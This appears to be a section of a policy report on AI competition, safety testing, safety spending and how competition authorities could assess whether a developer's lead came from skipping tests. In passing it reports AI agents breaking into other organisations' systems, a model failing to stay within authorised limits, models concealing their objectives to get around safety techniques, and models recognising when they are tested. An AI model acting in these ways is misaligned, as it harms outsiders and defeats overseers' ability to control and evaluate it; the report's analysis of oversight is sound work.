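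Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The model counts harm when it reaches a firm as a fine or a loss of reputation. It is therefore somewhat relevant to a bank's chatbot that invents account balances, but almost irrelevant to an intruder who uses AI to attack a water company. It also assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business, which is doubtful for frontier developers.

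### What developers say they will do if rivals are careless

Researchers have no records for AI comparable to the inspection records from New York. There are only a few frontier developers, they keep no common record of how long they test their models, and those models have become far more capable while competition has grown. The direct evidence consists mainly of company policies, press reports and a few decisions to stop work.

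Some developers acknowledge in their safety policies that competition may lower their standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, said that the company might relax its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI could do so only if the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

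Under such a clause, if accepted practice called for ten weeks of testing and a rival released a dangerous model after two, a developer could cut its own testing to three weeks and still be the more careful of the two. The least careful company would then influence how much testing everyone else does. The condition about overall risk may prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it was met. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but not that it has lowered its safeguards because of a rival.

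Anthropic makes a similar admission by promising to delay only while it has a "significant lead". Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* treated the change as a sign of competitive pressure, and cited a warning by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by resisting binding rules for years. If he is right, competition is only part of the cause, since the same companies could compete just as hard if the law required testing.

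A dispute with the US government around the same time showed that one company's refusal may achieve little. Anthropic would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department with models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, so the refusal may have won it some other users. The dispute was about permitted uses, so it is not evidence of how thoroughly either company tests its models.

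### Shorter testing

Reports of shortened safety tests are more direct evidence of whether developers have become less careful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023, while some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made the work more efficient.

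Both explanations could be true. OpenAI had fewer serious rivals when it tested GPT-4, so the change fits the theory that a long lead gives a developer time to be careful. But developers had also begun to release models more often, and a small improvement on a familiar model may need less testing than a new generation. Automated tests can cover more cases in a day than a person can in a month, although they may miss a danger nobody thought to test for. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know how long the testers had, what they looked for, and what they failed to find.

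The inspection studies suggest that comparing how much developers test when a rival is about to release a similar model and when none is would be better than tracking one company over time. If competition shortens tests, developers are likely to test less when a rival's release is near, and the difference is likely to be largest for dangers to outsiders. Nobody outside the companies has the data to make this comparison.

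### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work on safety grounds while competing hard with each other. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

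In September OpenAI went further and paused all other training and tool use by its most capable models, saying it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI made these decisions in the same weeks that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon.

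These decisions disprove the strongest version of the race argument, that a developer with close rivals can never risk stopping. They do not show that developers are as careful with competition as they would be without it. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have paused earlier or for longer with a two-year lead. The pauses also followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. By then, harm to outsiders was public and regulators and customers were paying attention, so the companies had more to lose than usual by carrying on. This kind of evidence also leaves out developers that skip tests and have no visible accident.

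The summer pauses probably hurt the companies' competitive positions less than they seemed to. Two weeks is a fifth of the ten weeks that B skipped, and OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic was also holding back some work at around that time, so neither company was completely free to pull ahead while the other paused. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI gave up a planned release just as its rivals were bringing out new models. But it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up an improvement and kept its place among the leaders. A company without a competitive model on the market would have lost much more by making the same decision.

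## Whether customers pay for safety and leaders spend the profits on it

A developer that shelves a model for safety reasons immediately gives up sales. People who would let a careful developer earn high profits assume that its safety work will later win customers, and that it will spend part of the revenue from them on more safety work. Either assumption could fail without the other. Hospitals might choose Developer A for its model's speed and hardly notice its safety tests, or they might pay extra for the tests while A spends the money on making its next model faster.

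### How safety work can win customers

Reliability and security are the easiest kinds of safety to sell. A bank saves money when a model invents fewer account balances, and it keeps customers when the model doesn't leak their details. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability, security and business value as challenges for AI adoption.

In Tsoy's model, safety work can be profitable even if nobody blames the developer for a chatbot's mistakes, because a customer such as a travel agency will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. But the fee reflects only harm that the agency itself would bear, so it gives the developer no reason to prevent harm to others, such as damage to a stranger's water supply.

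Safety work can also get a developer into sectors where buyers need someone else's approval. A hospital's insurer might insist on AI testing, as insurers insisted on accredited alarms in the *Grinnell* case. If the policy covers claims by people outside the hospital, the insurer has a reason to protect them too, and can give the hospital the same reason through the premium it charges. This works only for harm that somebody will insure. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

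Some training methods make a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Work like this could give a developer a lead in capability, though rivals soon adopted this method.

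Making a model safer can make it less useful. A model that refuses to help intruders will sometimes refuse an honest security engineer, and researchers call the lost usefulness an alignment tax. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, because each firm already aims for the trade-off that costs it least and more data only bring the model closer to it. This assumption is reasonable for preventing a model from inventing account balances, but less so for refusals that protect outsiders, because the trade-off that costs a firm least may involve too few such refusals.

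A reputation for care can attract staff as well as customers. Engineers who worry about AI may prefer to work for A, perhaps for less money, and their skill then improves its models in ways unrelated to safety. A can therefore gain from protecting outsiders, since an engineer may care about the water company's households even if A's customers don't. But engineers choose A based on what they believe about it, and they may learn the truth only after they join.

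If a law later requires the tests that A already runs, A can keep selling while B stops to catch up. Legislators can require protection for anyone, so such a law can reward A as much for protecting outsiders as for protecting buyers. A can't count on this advantage, though, because the law may never pass or may require different tests.

### Why businesses choose a supplier

About 85 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to *Meet the Father of Claude*, a report by the investment firm InterCapital. The report credits Anthropic's success first to coding and then, in regulated sectors, to safety and governance. It puts Anthropic's share of business use of AI for coding at between 42 and 54 per cent, against 21 per cent for OpenAI. It describes these figures as independent, but they match numbers published in 2025 by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm with a stake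 in Anthropic. The figures also measure what customers use models for, which is only indirect evidence of why they chose them.

Menlo asked about reasons more directly in a 2024 survey of 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. When companies moved to a new model, 46 per cent cited security and safety, 44 per cent price, 42 per cent performance and 41 per cent new capabilities. These gaps are too small to mean much, because the sampling error for 600 answers is about four points either way. The survey also put security and safety in one category, so managers afraid of leaking client records would have given the same answer as managers afraid of helping an intruder, and the first group is surely larger.

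In 2025 Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and concluded that better performance, more than lower prices, led them to change models. Only 11 per cent had changed supplier in the previous year. Menlo was an investor in Anthropic, whose models were strong at coding by then, so it had as much to gain from a survey that favoured performance as from one that favoured safety.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, attributing Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Any developer could have chosen that focus without spending more on safety. That focus may still have encouraged some kinds of safety work, since a company that sells to banks has to care about data leaks.

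A few large customers have a lot of influence over what Anthropic is rewarded for. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic would have a strong reason to do more testing if one of the five insisted on it, and just as strong a reason to relax its safeguards if one complained that the model refused too many requests.

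### The dispute with the Defense Department

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department gives some evidence of how buyers act, rather than what they say in surveys, when a developer loses business to protect outsiders. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would mostly protect people who are not its customers.

Nolan reports that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court let the designation stand in September, and Anthropic wants the full court to reconsider.

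The direct loss was probably small. In July 2025 the department had given Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Spread evenly, the full amount would have brought in about $50 million in the first half of 2026, or 0.3 per cent of the company's revenue for that period. How much business Anthropic lost at other agencies is not public, and the designation may also have put off companies that sell to the military. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The warning is weak evidence that any did, because companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus.

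Consumers quickly pushed Claude up Apple's download chart, and Axios took this as a sign that choosing competitive power over safety may not win them over. Free downloads bring in no money themselves, but they may lead to sales. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus on how individuals who like Claude persuade their colleagues to use it, until a whole organisation adopts it. Some people who downloaded the app to support Anthropic may therefore have brought it to work.

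The number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 in early April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. But Anthropic's sales were already rising very fast, and large companies often take months to choose a supplier, so many of the customers who passed $1 million by April had probably started buying before the dispute. We can't credit the refusal with these sales without knowing how many Anthropic would have made anyway.

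The next two quarters suggest that the quality of the models was the main cause. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. The increase shrank from $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion, although Anthropic had kept its limits on military use and had largely won in the district court. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, blames the slowdown mainly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions a claim that AI use falls in the summer. The refusal may still have affected sales, but better models from rivals could outweigh any such effect.

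The dispute does show that a developer can refuse a powerful customer for the sake of outsiders and still grow. But the refusal was front-page news, and people could learn of it without inspecting a model. Ten weeks of careful testing gets no such publicity, so a developer can't assume that customers would reward the testing in the same way.

### Customers after the incidents of summer 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents that summer tested the opposite case, in which a developer's failure harms outsiders. No published survey seems to cover whether the incidents changed what business customers bought. Revenue is only a rough guide. Many of Anthropic's customers could have left at short notice, yet its sales rose by 45 per cent in the third quarter, so they did not leave in large numbers. But a few cautious banks could have left without visibly changing the total.

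Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled in that quarter relative to OpenAI and others. OpenAI also had incidents, so customers who switched to it from Anthropic were probably not looking for a developer with a clean record. A better test would compare both companies with a developer that had no public incident, and look separately at hospitals, banks and other buyers with the most reason to worry.

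The third quarter also suggests that safety work can drive customers away from a developer. Mowshowitz lists data retention, or storing what customers type, among the problems with Anthropic's Fable model. Stored records can help a developer find intruders misusing its model, but a bank may want its data deleted at once. A developer that keeps records to protect outsiders may lose the bank to a rival that keeps none.

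### What developers disclose about safety spending

Even if safety did bring in large profits, the argument would work only if developers spent some of them on more safety. Little information is available on whether they do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the most useful figure, Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. Research and development by AI itself took about 12 per cent. The figures cover a single week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety.

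Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on the cost of safety computing. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Part of that paid for running models for customers, but even if research had used all of it, safety's 6 per cent share would have cost about $540 million, or 3.3 per cent of revenue. If research used half, safety computing cost about $270 million. Both estimates assume that the week in July was typical, and neither includes salaries.

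They also leave out the cost of delay. The prospectus discloses that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The sales it lost by waiting could be worth more than all the computing power it used for safety, but they won't appear as a cost in any accounts.

Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether safety spending has grown with revenue, because the figures omit safety's share of research computing in the first half of 2025. Between that period and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold, while its computing costs rose less than fourfold, from $2.33 billion. If research used the same share of all computing in both periods, safety's share of research computing would have had to rise from about 1.6 per cent to 6 per cent for safety computing to keep pace with revenue. If its share was already 6 per cent in 2025, safety computing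 would have grown much more slowly than revenue.

Information about safety staff is older and just as patchy. In August 2024 Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent so far in 2024. The same month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune that its group working on the long-term dangers of AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. Both companies were growing quickly at the time, so a commercially successful company can evidently either expand or shrink its safety staff. The DeepMind figures come from the team itself and the OpenAI figures from a critic, and the two sources may define safety work differently.

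Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automating AI research speeds up capability work more than safety work. They propose measurements that would help, including how research budgets are divided between capital, such as computers, and people.

Anthropic's stock-market filing would have been a natural place to publish such numbers. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Such a document could report safety spending in the same form every year.

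### OpenAI's 20 per cent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a safety team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the matter then told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Most of these people sympathised with the team, but Leike's statement supports their account.

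OpenAI's revenue rose fast in those ten months, so falling sales don't explain why the promise failed. Other projects needed the same chips, and a popular product increases demand for them because serving each new user takes computing power. Commercial success can therefore make it harder for a safety team to get chips, even when the company has more money.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not of what it would acquire later. If the company had 100 units then and 1,000 units three years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2 per cent of the new total. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's analysis from September 2026 discusses reserving computing resources for safety work, but only as an example of what a developer could do.

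### Whether more profit would mean more safety

Rose's study of airlines suggests that a developer short of money may cut its safety work, but a rich developer will not necessarily keep adding to it. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June. That is more than 240 times the highest estimate above of its spending on safety computing over six months. Some of the money is needed for the huge amounts of computing power Anthropic has promised to buy, but the company could still pay to double its safety computing now, and a higher profit margin would make little difference.

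In 1994 the economists Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied eleven American companies that had received large, unexpected sums by winning or settling lawsuits. The money didn't change which investments were worth making. They concluded that managers mainly used it to keep their companies independent and themselves in charge. The sample is very small and none of the cases involved AI, but the study is a reason to doubt that companies automatically spend extra profit on what the public would most like them to fund.

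Anthropic's stated plans put capability first. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. He also thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety. That might be because the company wrote it for investors, who would rather hear about growth. If so, the filing understates Anthropic's commitment to safety, but it also shows that the company expects its future owners to see safety spending as a cost.

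Anthropic's legal form gives it more freedom than most companies have to spend money to benefit outsiders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint most of the board. Neither arrangement sets a minimum for safety spending, and under Delaware law only stockholders, not other people affected by the company's conduct, can sue to enforce the balance.

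The seven co-founders will also hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together could overrule the trust. So whether Anthropic spends its profits on more safety will depend heavily on what the seven founders want, which competition policy doesn't influence. Founders who care about safety could fund it from an ordinary profit, and those who don't would need a reason from customers or the law to fund it, however large the profit.

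More spending may also buy less protection than it used to. According to Nolan, Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that its models increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research, and that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company expects it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Under these conditions, a developer could double its safety budget and still know less about its newest model than about the previous one.

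## How a regulator could tell the two kinds of lead apart

If a developer can double its safety budget and still know less about its newest model, a competition authority won't learn much from the budget. It would have to reconstruct what happened before the release and compare that with what should have happened. Four questions cover most of this work:

1. What produced the lead?
2. What safety work was due before release, and did the developer do it?
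3. How much of the lead would remain if the developer had done all of that work?
4. Does the conduct that rivals complain about make anyone safer?

The authority has to ask the last question even when the other answers favour the leader, because a developer can win hospital customers through careful testing and then lock them in with contracts that make no one safer.

### What produced the lead

A lead usually has several causes. Hospitals may choose Developer A for its safety tests, but also because its model is more capable, their cloud company already resells it, or A was the first to sell to hospitals. Surveys are poor at separating these causes, so an authority would do better to study individual cases in which developers competed for a customer.

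Public hospitals often give each bid marks for price, performance and security. A regulator that collected the marks could remove the safety-related ones and see who would then have won. Suppose A won 36 of 50 tenders and would still have won 16 without its safety marks (these figures, like those in the other examples here, are invented). Safety then decided 20 tenders, more than half of A's wins. This is a rough estimate, because bidders would have made different offers if safety had earned no marks, but it is better than asking hospital managers a year later what they cared about.

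For Developer B, the most important evidence is when it won its customers. If B signed ten hospitals a week while it alone offered the newest model, and three a week after A released its own, the early release probably explains much of B's lead. Investigators could check this against the sales team's notes on lost bids and against the contracts, which may include a promise to finish certain tests. Messages written before anyone complained deserve more weight than explanations that lawyers prepared afterwards.

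### What safety work was due

Safety work is due if the law requires it, if the developer promised it, or if accepted practice calls for it. American state laws rely heavily on promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must comply with its framework but largely decides what to promise in it. The bill and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both state that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but neither passage specifies how many weeks of work due care requires.

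An authority that checked developers only against their own promises would favour those that promise little. Developer A would fail the check if it promised ten weeks of tests and did nine weeks, while developer B would pass by promising two weeks and doing two.

Developers can also change their promises. In California, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. B could weaken its framework on Monday, release its model on Tuesday, and tell the public three weeks later. To prevent this, an authority could hold B to the framework that was in force when it planned the tests.

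Accepted practice gives a common measure, but an authority may struggle to find out what that practice is. In June 2026 the President ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government had discussed its rules for frontier models with the largest developers but was not publishing them. A state or European authority could hardly hold B to rules that the authority itself cannot read.

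Practice also changes over time. If every developer cuts its tests from ten weeks to two in the same year, two weeks becomes normal and nobody looks careless by comparison. The developers might reply, as OpenAI did in 2025, that automation lets them test faster. An authority could check this by running the new tests on an old model whose faults are already known. If slow tests once found 20 faults in that model and the quick ones find 19, the developer has probably become more efficient. If the quick ones find only 11, it has lost something along with the time. (Even a good result would not prove that the quick tests can find new kinds of fault in a new model.)

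Investigators would compare B's test plan with the logs of the computers that ran the tests, which show when each test began and ended and are harder to alter than a report. Investigators would also need B's reasons for cancelling tests, because cutting corners means skipping work to save time or money. An engineer who dropped a test because it would delay the launch probably did something wrong, unlike one who dropped it because an earlier run had made it redundant.

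### How much of the lead would remain

B may have cut corners without gaining its whole lead that way. The authority therefore has to estimate when each developer would have released its model if it had done the work. In the simplest case,

remaining lead = actual lead − weeks B saved + weeks its rival saved

If A skipped no tests and B skipped ten weeks of them, B's six-week lead disappears, because B would have released four weeks after A had it run the tests. If B led by twenty weeks, it would still have led by ten, and those ten weeks must have another cause, such as better engineers.

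The final term is there because rivals may have cut corners too. Add a Developer C to the example:

| Developer | Actual release | Weeks of testing skipped | Release with the tests done |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Week 0 | 10 | Week 10 |
| C | Week 6 | 8 | Week 14 |
| A | Week 9 | 0 | Week 9 |

B was six weeks ahead of C and nine ahead of A, the only one of the three that had done all the tests. If B and C had done them too, A would have come first by a week, with B second and C third. An authority that compared B only with C, its nearest rival at the time, would overlook A and credit B with a genuine four-week lead.

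Ten weeks of testing don't always cause ten weeks of delay. If B could have run six of those weeks alongside other preparations, skipping the tests saved only four weeks, and two weeks of a six-week lead would remain. The tests might also have found a fault. Suppose there was a one-in-four chance of finding one that would have taken eight weeks to repair. If B had a twenty-week lead and testing alone would have caused the full ten weeks of delay, the lead would have shrunk to ten weeks or, with a 25 per cent chance, to two. The authority should report both outcomes, because the average of eight weeks describes neither.

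A's release date may depend on B's. If A hurried because B was already selling, A would have released later had B waited, so the simple calculation makes B's position look worse than it was. A's project schedules from before B's release would show what A had planned.

Finally, the authority has to estimate how many customers B gained from its six-week lead. If B signed 60 hospitals while it was alone on the market and 150 over the year, the missing tests may directly account for 40 per cent of the hospitals it signed that year. They may account for more if later hospitals chose B because others already used it. The authority can work out the direct effect fairly precisely from contract dates, but estimating the indirect effect would require interviews with the hospitals and much more guesswork.

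### Whether the conduct serves safety

To judge whether a restriction serves safety, an authority would start with the specific danger the developer says it prevents. Suppose A requires hospitals to use its own monitoring software and says other software lets patient records leak. The authority could check this claim against incident records. Two leaks per 1,000 months of use at hospitals with A's software, compared with six at hospitals with other software, would support the claim, provided the two groups were otherwise alike. But at those rates, 100 hospitals in each group would have about two and seven leaks in a year, and that difference could be due to chance. An outside evaluator could learn more by attacking both programs in a laboratory.

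The length of the restriction matters too. If A needs six months to make its system safe for other companies' software, it has no safety reason for a five-year exclusive contract. The authority should also ask whether A could have certified other programs instead of excluding them all. Internal messages can show when employees first raised the safety concern. A warning that A's engineers wrote before the sales team proposed the restriction would be much more convincing than one they wrote after a rival complained.

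### What records the new laws will supply

An authority will have more to work with over the next two years, as laws and voluntary commitments start to produce records.

| Source | Records | From |
|---|---|---|
| California | Published frameworks, release dates and summaries of risk assessments; confidential incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York | Similar disclosures; confidential incident reports | January 2027 |
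| Illinois | Published frameworks and a yearly independent audit | January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Yearly reports from national AI regulators to competition authorities | August 2026 |
| White House accord | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors to a board committee | No date set |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing checks by outsiders who work inside the company | Anthropic committed itself in September 2026 |

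In its California report, a large developer must give its model's release date, summarise its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It does not have to say when the tests began or how long they lasted, which is the information that would matter most in B's case. A reader could learn what B found without learning that B stopped testing ten weeks early.

New York might fill this gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator will have broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says a new office within the regulator will use that power. If the office asked for test dates, competition authorities could compare developers more easily.

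Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions. The audit report must describe any material departure from the Act's requirements and the developer's reasons for it. The Act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an audit could expose B's missing ten weeks of tests if B's framework had promised them. If accepted practice called for the tests but B's framework did not, the auditor would have no duty to mention that they were missing. Audits are also annual, so the findings could arrive many months after the release.

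The developer chooses and pays its auditor, much as drivers in New York choose the garage that inspects their car. Illinois forbids the developer and auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. But an auditor may still hope the developer will hire it again next year.

California and Illinois also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes published reports somewhat more reliable as evidence. In Illinois, though, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is what Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of sales. A developer's fear of losing customers or facing a larger lawsuit probably does more to keep it honest.

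There will be few incident reports, because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. In California and Illinois, a developer must report an incident if it causes death or bodily injury or if a catastrophic risk materializes. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody may fall outside these categories.

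### Whether a competition authority may see them

Anyone can read the published frameworks, but fewer people see the confidential incident reports. The California law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office or the attorney general may pass the report to the federal government or to appropriate state agencies, so it could reach the FTC or the Justice Department. Illinois has a similar rule with a 72-hour deadline. Neither state's list of recipients includes foreign authorities such as the European Commission.

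Officials in both states must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before they pass on a report. New York's office may consider such risks but doesn't have to, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, which suggests that it will have more discretion. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They will publish yearly summaries, but these will contain only anonymous totals, which an authority can't use to decide whether B cut corners.

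In Illinois the attorney general, who also enforces antitrust law, receives incident reports and redacted audits directly. Within that office, however, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about a developer's own use of its models.

A regulator could also hear from employees. California and Illinois bar developers from punishing workers who manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell a federal authority about a breach of the act or a substantial danger to the public. A tester who knew that B had broken its framework could therefore go to the FTC, but might have no protection if they knew only that B had departed from accepted practice. New York's act doesn't protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

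A competitor has fewer options. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, so A could not sue under them to obtain B's test records. A could still ask for those records in an antitrust suit, if it had enough evidence to bring one.

The European Commission's *Article 74* requires national market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on sale in the EU, to report each year to the Commission and national competition authorities anything they found that may interest competition enforcers. This duty gives competition authorities no right to request a particular file. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act* adds that market surveillance authorities can inspect a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, but that the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If a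 national authority found that the maker of a hospital tool had skipped tests, it might have to report this. The duty does not obviously cover what the AI Office learns about the model underlying the tool.

These limits matter most before an investigation begins. Once an American or European authority opens one, it can order the developer to hand over its own copies, including documents that no agency may publish. The state laws help ensure that those documents still exist. A California developer must keep for five years anything it redacts from its published reports. An Illinois developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterward. The Android Auto dispute lasted more than six years, so five years may not always be enough.

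### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to monitoring its models during training and use, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, hiring an outside auditor or evaluator, and setting up an independent board committee to receive the results.

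These reports could be valuable evidence, but the accord doesn't require anyone to show them to an authority. Gan points out that it doesn't require companies to publish audit results and sets no penalties. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe one method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies' audits may not be comparable. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that auditors are to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". B's auditor could therefore approve its controls if B had intended to test for two weeks and did so.

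The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards. In time, these standards may give authorities a description of accepted practice, though the leading companies will have written it.

Embedded evaluators would see more than annual auditors. Under Dario Amodei's proposal, an independent organisation such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, would have continuing access to a developer's systems and training, much like an employee. Holland & Knight, a law firm, describes three tasks: checking that the company follows its safety rules, reporting incidents as they happen, and assessing the models independently. An evaluator inside B would know within days that B had cancelled ten weeks of tests, while an annual auditor might not find out until the following year.

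Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. A bank supervisor has legal powers and reports to the state, whereas an embedded evaluator would enter by agreement. Its terms would presumably determine what the evaluator could tell a competition authority. Developers could agree to let evaluators share test dates with authorities. Without that permission, an authority might have to demand the evaluator's notes through a formal investigation, and developers that expected this might tell their evaluators less.

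### Measurements that mislead

Even an authority with all these records could misread them. Safety spending is the easiest figure to compare, but two industries with the same safety budgets can face very different risks. In one of Gan's scenarios, every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. If the labs are racing, they also speed up, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. If they follow a common rule on the pace of research, the same safety share leaves a risk of about 4 per cent.

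Test scores have a different weakness, which is that a developer can raise its scores on some safety tests simply by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on capability tests into one score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. Several popular safety tests followed it closely, but on some tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse.

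An authority could adjust for capability by comparing each model's safety score with the scores of similarly capable models. Suppose developer A's model scores 90 on a safety test and developer B's scores 80. If models as capable as A's typically score 89 and models as capable as B's typically score 74, B's model did six points better than expected and A's only one. The adjustment helps to show how much care each developer took, but people whom a model could harm need to know how dangerous it is, whatever the reason.

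A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have closed. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but an authority would be wise to compare the model's test results with records of its behaviour in ordinary use.

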